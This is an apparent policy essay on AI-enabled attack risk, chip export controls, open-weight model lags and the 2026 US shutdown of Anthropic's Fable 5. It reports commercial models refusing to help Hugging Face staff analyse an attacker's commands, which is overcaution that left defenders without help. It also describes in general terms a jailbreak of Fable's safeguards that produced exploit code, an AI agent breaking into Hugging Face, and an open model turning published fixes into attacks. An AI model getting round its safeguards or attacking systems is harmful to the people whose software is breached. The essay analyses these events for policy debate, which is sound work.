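| The main ways to cause great harm are biological, chemical and cyber | The first major attack is an AI-assisted bombing or shooting |
| An open-weight model may match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 by about Christmas 2026 | No such model does so in independent tests by then |
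| There are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already | Almost nothing, since a risk can be credible even if no attack follows |

The forecast about safeguards needs the most care because, after an attack, people could easily say that the model's safeguards must have been poor. Testers therefore have to publish their ratings beforehand. The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark could help once others have checked its grades.

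"AI-enabled" is also hard to define. If Boko Haram had killed 51 people at the base it reached by motorcycle, the attack would have passed the threshold for deaths, and AI would have helped. But the riders might have learned to jump the trenches without AI. Either way, the paper's predictions would not cover the attack, because they concern only cyber, biological and chemical terrorism.

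## Limits on chips, computing power and downloadable models

Casper expects the first major AI-enabled attack to involve an open-weight or badly safeguarded model. Since 2022, though, American policy has mostly restricted the chips that developers need to train frontier models.

### Why governments chose computing power

Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, described the technology as a product of data, algorithms and computing power. He thought that people overrated data as a strategic asset and that chips gave the United States a more lasting advantage, because few places make them and a government can stop them at a border. Gupta and Reddie (2026) trace how this idea became policy in *The LLM Mirage*. The idea fitted research at Baidu and OpenAI, which had shown that models improve predictably as developers add data, parameters and computation. A developer's computing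 budget therefore began to look like a measure of how capable its next model would be.

Chips also suit export controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes an earlier study that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Nvidia designs most frontier chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a rule that binds a few firms can have effects worldwide. Officials can't restrict an algorithm this way once someone has published it.

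An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, 29,000 H100s would take about 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, a number the United States later adopted as a threshold. Only companies and states train models on this scale, so limits on computing power affect terrorists only by changing which models they can get.

### From chip controls to country quotas

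The first large step came on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, put controls on advanced chips and on computers that contain them. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarises the rule, which defined an advanced chip by its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. When the bureau tightened the rules in October 2023, it said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

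The 2022 rule restricted sales to the country it named as the danger, so the restriction matched the stated threat fairly well. But the same chip can train a missile's guidance system or a video app's recommendation system, and the rule treated buyers alike whichever use they intended. That is defensible if officials cannot trust customers' promises about who will use the chips, though it hurts many companies with no military business.

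Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 warned instead that AI could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and could enable powerful cyberattacks. Yet it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever those models could do. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order only required developers to report on these models. A crude threshold is easier to justify for a reporting requirement than for a ban, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to file some paperwork.

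In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended chip licensing to the whole world. Close allies got easy access, China and other countries of concern got almost none, and most of the rest, including Poland and Switzerland, got quotas, typically roughly 50,000 leading chips per country through 2027. The framework also controlled model weights for the first time, but only those that a developer had kept private. A foreign company might need permission to receive a private model even if anyone could download a published one with the same abilities. Exempting published models makes much more sense if the goal is to protect an American lead over China than if it is to keep AI from terrorists.

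The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. Gupta and Reddie point out that the Commerce Department complained of burdens on American companies and damage to diplomacy but did not discuss the misuse the rule was supposed to prevent.

### Sales to China and rented chips

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia could ship at most half as many chips to China as it shipped to American customers. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff. The screening and testing served security, but the shipping limit protected American customers' supply and the tariff raised money.

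The screening looks weak. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that The New York Times visited the listed address of New Matrix, an approved buyer, and found an empty building. Corporate records tied the company's owners to an investment firm under American restrictions. If the danger is still the Chinese military, the rules should have caught such buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

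In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By then Beijing was also an obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s but made them keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

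Financial Express repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to late October, which would come to $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the usual price. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments to China but did not explain why (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

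That same week the government also restricted the renting of chips abroad. A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them in, say, Malaysia. The bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, which took effect on November 19, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. TechCrunch estimates the limit at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

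Running at 40% of their peak, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore covers customers with far too little computing power to train a frontier model, although they might be adapting one or running many copies of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop customers from using rented chips to get round the existing restrictions. The rule takes some account of what the chips are for, since it exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

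The November rule also formally abolished the Diffusion Framework, including its control on model weights. However, the government kept applying its controls worldwide to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The case against counting computation

Gupta and Reddie think these policies rest on the mistaken belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the computation that went into it. They call this belief the "LLM mirage", after large language models. Their best counterexamples are two military projects that don't need restricted chips. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200 chip. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is meant for training a model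 to spot radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

These examples count heavily against the 2022 controls if the aim was to keep AI out of Chinese weapons in general. They count less against the 2023 order, because software that recognises tanks does not help anyone grow a virus, and the examples do not show that large systems are safe. The order's lower biological threshold also shows that its drafters had considered small specialised systems.

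Gupta and Reddie add that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the rules. DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 limits and which the 2023 revision then barred. R1 is therefore partly evidence that officials had set the 2022 limits at the wrong level.

They also complain that the rules never defined the harm. Officials warned about weapons and cyberattacks but regulated processing speed, so nobody could say what evidence would justify a higher or lower limit. The debate could then shift to sales and industrial advantage. The H200 decision fits this account well, since Kessler defended it partly by saying that sales to China would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

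The November rule fits less well, because it tightened the controls at some cost to American sales. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. That looks more like a continuing fight over what the controls are for than a steady drift. Even a precise definition might not have prevented the 2025 reversals, since a government can understand a danger and still accept it in exchange for money or a trade deal.

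Gupta and Reddie would define weaponized AI as a system that someone deliberately uses to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or that could immediately cause such harm. They would measure that ability with regularly updated tests. But a model that can write code to exploit unknown software flaws would count as a weapon whatever its developer intended, including the model that helped Mozilla repair Firefox. The tests also require a finished model, while officials must decide on chip licences before training starts, so the tests could more easily supplement a limit on computation than replace it.

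### Whether the controls slowed China

Supporters of chip controls can answer that a limit can be useful without catching every weapon. The best sign that the controls have some effect is the trouble people take to evade them, since people rarely smuggle what they can buy legally at the same price. Gomes recounts that American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

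The United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI computing clusters in 2025, and China had about 15%. Part of that gap comes from higher American spending, and nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the export controls. Despite this gap in computing power, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public American models.

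Copying may explain some of this. Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

A shortage of chips may limit how many copies of a model China can run more than it limits the quality of its best model. A laboratory with an excellent model but few chips can serve fewer customers or run fewer automated hackers, and a ranking of models would not show this. A small gap in test scores is therefore poor evidence that the controls failed. There is good evidence that the controls made chips scarcer in China, but it does not establish that they slowed Chinese military AI, which was their original purpose.

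### Countries that go without

Critics say these restrictions do the most harm to countries that threaten nobody. According to research that Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 have regions with the chips that AI needs. China and the United States have 49 such regions between them, and the rest of the world has 52. Gupta and Reddie argue that what Washington regards as security amounts to enforced underdevelopment for much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They add that the controls ignore imported surveillance software, which runs on ordinary hardware and is a more immediate danger in those places.

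Most of the gap in computing power comes from a lack of money and electricity, and would remain if Washington abolished its controls. A quota of 50,000 chips would not have limited a country that has none. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Haiti, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the group whose companies the November rule treats like Chinese ones. These countries are in the group because of arms embargoes, not because of anything they have done with AI. The rule has little effect in Haiti, where few companies want to rent 750 H100s.

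Middle-income countries have a stronger complaint. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia or Thailand, as well as to high-income Singapore, because the US government thinks chips there are unusually likely to reach unauthorised users. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting rules. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore have to wait for chips that an American competitor in São Paulo can get without a licence. The requirement may reduce smuggling, but it also makes Brazil more dependent on American suppliers.

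### How far behind downloadable models are

A country unable to train its own model can still download one. The chip rules do not remove weights that are already online, and the most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

In late July 2026, days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. @IT reports that 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models by the end of that week. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which openly favours such models, says Washington debated a ban and decided against it. A ban could have kept American businesses from depending on China, but it would not have stopped a terrorist in another country from using the model.

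The benefit of withholding a model depends on how soon an open one matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and the gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The lags at release show no obvious long-term trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

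The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates a gap of six to seven months. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla estimate of four months for Chinese models, based on the length of task a model can complete.

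| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The two cyber estimates overlap, so they do not show that the gap widened between July and October. All five estimates are measured from the date a closed model becomes public, but the company may have had the model privately for months before then.

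The lag is longer than any of these figures for someone with a single computer. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, and the best open model that fits on one chip scores far lower. Renting computing power is a cheap way to avoid this problem. The AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model performed worse.

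### Who a delay helps

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the decision to publish an AI system's weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish at once with safeguards, or publish with hardly any. Commey defines society's welfare as the benefit of wider access, minus the harm from attacks, minus a one-time penalty for publishing because nobody can recall published weights.

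The result depends on how quickly different groups find a substitute for a model that the developer withholds. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, might steal the model, distil it or use a foreign rival. If they find a substitute faster than ordinary defenders, such as small hospitals and volunteer programmers, withholding the model gives the adversaries more time with the capability than defenders get. Commey's illustrative starting values are success rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Opportunists, who have no other way to get the capability, gain most from publication.

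A head start works only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. If they deploy it at a rate of μ a year, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ_S = 4), and the head start lasts one year. The chance of success is about 11% (0.111 × 0.989), and an endless head start would hardly improve it.

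If the developer never publishes, the formula becomes the adversaries' average wait divided by the sum of the two waits. The table uses waits close to the general and cyber lags.

| Defenders' average time to deploy protection | Adversaries wait 3 months | Adversaries wait 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 87% | 93% |
| Five months | 38% | 57% |
| Two years | 11% | 21% |

A delay of a few months therefore helps a browser maker that patches within weeks a great deal, but does little for a water plant that replaces its software every few years. As Commey warns, the measured lags only roughly approximate how long adversaries wait, because a spy may steal a model sooner and a small gang may need longer to get an open one running. The formula also assumes that adversaries are equally likely to succeed on any day, including the first. If they instead have to wait for a rival's release about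 three months later, quick defenders are safer than the table suggests.

Commey also ranks the four policies. With the starting values, a head start of about 20 months followed by publication narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards. Publication with safeguards comes first in 44% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. But permanent control's share of wins rises from 8% to 32% when Commey widens the range of assumptions, so these percentages are a weak guide to which policy a government should choose.

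One incident shows how withholding AI assistance can hurt defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attacker's commands, but the models refused because the material looked malicious. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. The incident is a good argument for giving incident responders a model that will help them, though a company could also do that through verified access to a hosted model.

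Gomes argues that restricting open models may make everyone less safe, because users will move to places where nobody can supervise them. The evidence for this is thin. Chip smuggling shows that people evade chip controls, but not that they would evade limits on open models. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, but that is evidence of people ignoring office rules, not of users moving elsewhere to avoid a ban on open weights.

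Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Gomes would build the supervision into chips, which would also keep signed records of large training runs. That could help governments verify what a big data centre is doing. It would not cover a small model on an old laptop, and Gomes stresses that such models are spreading.

Delay is also worth less if protection reaches users slowly. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the open model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so browser makers need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it. The rush to repair software is already straining people. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a flood of serious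 flaws known as "Black October" and guesses that it has brought more people and money into patching.

A delay of months allows less preparation against biological weapons, because building up vaccine production or passing a DNA-screening law can take years. The delay helps mostly by preventing attacks while it lasts.

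## Government control over who may use a model

Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model. In June 2026 the US government used the same body of law to stop people from using two models already on the market.

### The June 2 order

Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. The order deals mostly with cybersecurity. It followed Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

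The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks. The National Security Agency and other agencies had to build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack, and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary scheme with developers. A developer that joined could ask whether an unfinished model was covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners.

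Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside the scheme. Other parts of the order look more like the resilience measures that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. It required officials to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools.

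Trump formally ruled out licensing only in the section on frontier models, which states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Three days on the market

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. That week, Anthropic also asked for a law letting the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*.

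On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned on an unrelated call with White House officials that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy did so the same day and also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model.

Accounts of the next morning differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

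A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

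On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use of its models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models.

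### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's account on X. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, which he linked to the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was not serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

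Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a fact the first statement left out. Anthropic then gave the same task to at least eight other models. All of them produced the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

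These are the company's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, gives them some outside support. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that she saw a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that the prompts served defensive work. If Chinese intelligence officers could get the same help from a Chinese model, keeping foreigners off Fable did not stop those officers from using this technique.

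The government could have made a better argument. An official who learned of a small hole in Fable's safeguards within days of the launch might reasonably fear a larger one. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and only the safeguards kept the public from using a model with the abilities of Mythos. But officials could have raised that fear earlier, since by Anthropic's account the US government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

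Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear what evidence the officials had, and that Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned this suspicion.

To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. The filter may have satisfied the government, but the company's own evidence indicates that it did not keep the capability from anyone.

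The two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily someone could learn the technique. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two and perhaps fairly high on the third, because the request was so simple.

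### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department gets its power over exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually changes the rules by publishing a regulation, but it can act faster with an "is informed" letter, in which its export bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence from then on. Officials have often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the tool is not new but calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

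The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that such users might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This could justify cutting off customers with suspected links to those countries' military intelligence, but it is a poor reason to cut off customers without such links, such as a hospital in Manchester.

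Lutnick also relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent a letter asking whether the department had first followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The hardest question is whether anything was exported. Fable's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and a user in France receives only the model's answers. For foreigners inside the United States, the government has to rely on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to that person's home country.

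Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt counts as a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 the export bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. But in a similar case, the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

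Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal basis plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. On that theory the answer itself is the export, which would support a ban on particular answers more readily than a ban on the whole model. To ban the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers while allowing others, which again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

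Government control over the weights has the strongest legal basis, but it would apply only to people who handle them, such as Anthropic's foreign engineers. Some of those engineers might be needed to repair the safeguards.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote use of controlled technology under export law. The bill would have had little purpose if the law already covered such use. This is good reason to think Lutnick's letter went too far as applied to ordinary users, though no court has to accept that argument. Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may not decide whether the letter went too far.

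### Licensing without a licence

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it widely. The company said it had done so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

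The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events as proof that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank is close to the Democrats, but statements by officials also support its claim. An administration official told Axios in June that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path laid out in the order (S&P Global, 2026).

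For Anthropic, the description was literally true for more than two weeks, because Lutnick's letter told the company how to apply for a licence. OpenAI's case is less clear. No law stopped it from releasing GPT-5.6, and it might have agreed to a short delay anyway. But it had just seen its main rival lose two products in an afternoon, so its agreement is weak evidence of what it would have chosen freely.

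There is also evidence against the claim. According to Politico, the government reviews only the best American models and exempts cheaper ones. The two known delays lasted 19 and 12 days, and both ended in a release. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases, but gave no count. If ARI is right, most cases have stayed secret.

The term "licensing" is slightly misleading here, because AI developers can be refused without the protections of an ordinary licensing system. Such a system has published conditions, a deadline and usually a right of appeal, and a company that meets the conditions can expect to get a licence.

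The administration finished its framework in early August and decided not to publish it. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, The Information reported that officials were refusing to release details. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

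### Secrecy, favouritism and lost trust

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government may review powerful models before release but objects to how it does so. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long stated the encryption key length or chip speed that triggers a control, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by announcing which hacking abilities lead to a review.

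Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy by arguing that there is little to reveal, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The scheme's real benefit, it says, is to give the government early notice of new abilities that it might use itself. This is a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, but it does not explain why a developer should be unable to find out what score would block its product.

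Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or who holds back a model that competes with a company his family has invested in. Neither is known to have happened.

It is uncertain whether favouritism explains the action against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the June letter. Jassy had warned about every developer's models, but Lutnick restricted only Anthropic's. But Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and two weeks later the government asked OpenAI for a delay too. That request is the best sign that officials were worried about what the models could do, although they treated OpenAI more gently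 than Anthropic, which they had threatened with prosecution.

The shutdown harmed some of the people it was supposed to protect. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that it hindered defensive work. The order also cut off the Project Glasswing partners that were using Mythos 5, but it did not affect attackers who relied on other models.

Government control over access may also make companies less candid. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that AI developers might tell the government less about their models in future. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, their chief executive reported it, and within about a day one of the world's most widely used models was no longer available. Other companies that find such weaknesses, especially in their own models, may be more cautious about whom they tell.

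Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, but British users still lost access when the US government changed its position. If allies respond by building their own models or adopting Chinese ones, the US government will have less control over who uses powerful AI.

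### The case for a power to stop a release

Many of these critics still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said so in its statement protesting the shutdown, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The main reason for government control is that a developer should not be the only judge of its own product. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and withdrawing its best model was bound to be expensive. Even if Anthropic was right that this jailbreak was minor, the next company to make such a claim may be wrong. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, adds that private testers cannot replace the government because they lack the security clearances. They cannot see what intelligence agencies know about who is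 trying to use a model and how.

Speed also matters because attackers can exploit a jailbreak within hours, while a new regulation takes months. The government's power to restrict access works for hosted models. Anthropic had made Fable unavailable worldwide by the end of the evening, which nobody could do with an open-weight model.

Officials should need more evidence for a longer halt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown costs $100 million a day and that a dangerous model left online would cause $20 billion of damage. A three-day halt is worthwhile if it has more than a 1.5% chance of preventing that damage, while a 19-day halt needs more than a 9.5% chance. This favours a power that officials can use quickly on limited evidence. Unlike Lutnick's letter, which had no end date, an order under that power would lapse within days unless officials persuaded someone independent to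 extend it.

Early access to a model is a milder power, and it mainly helps defenders who move quickly. Suppose trusted partners get a model 30 days before release, and adversaries need three months on average to find a substitute. Under Commey's formula for head starts, defenders who typically take two weeks to put protection in place have a 79% chance of doing so in time, while those who take five months have a 15% chance.

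### Bills before Congress

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make the voluntary review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and could generally release them only after following the agency's recommendations. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a developer could release a model if the government missed its deadline, so officials could not block it by doing nothing.

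The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, deals with models already in use. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut off a system after a serious incident, and fine it $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement excludes any newly launched model. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, although the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began in an internal OpenAI test.

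The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, relies more on outside inspection. Private verifiers licensed by the government would judge whether the largest developers keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

One definition in the bill excludes the risk from information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Under this definition, Anthropic could have defended itself in the argument about Fable by citing a textbook or a website, but not GPT-5.5. The restriction is sensible if companies might otherwise excuse their models by pointing to one another's, but it would also hold a developer responsible for abilities that any customer could get elsewhere.

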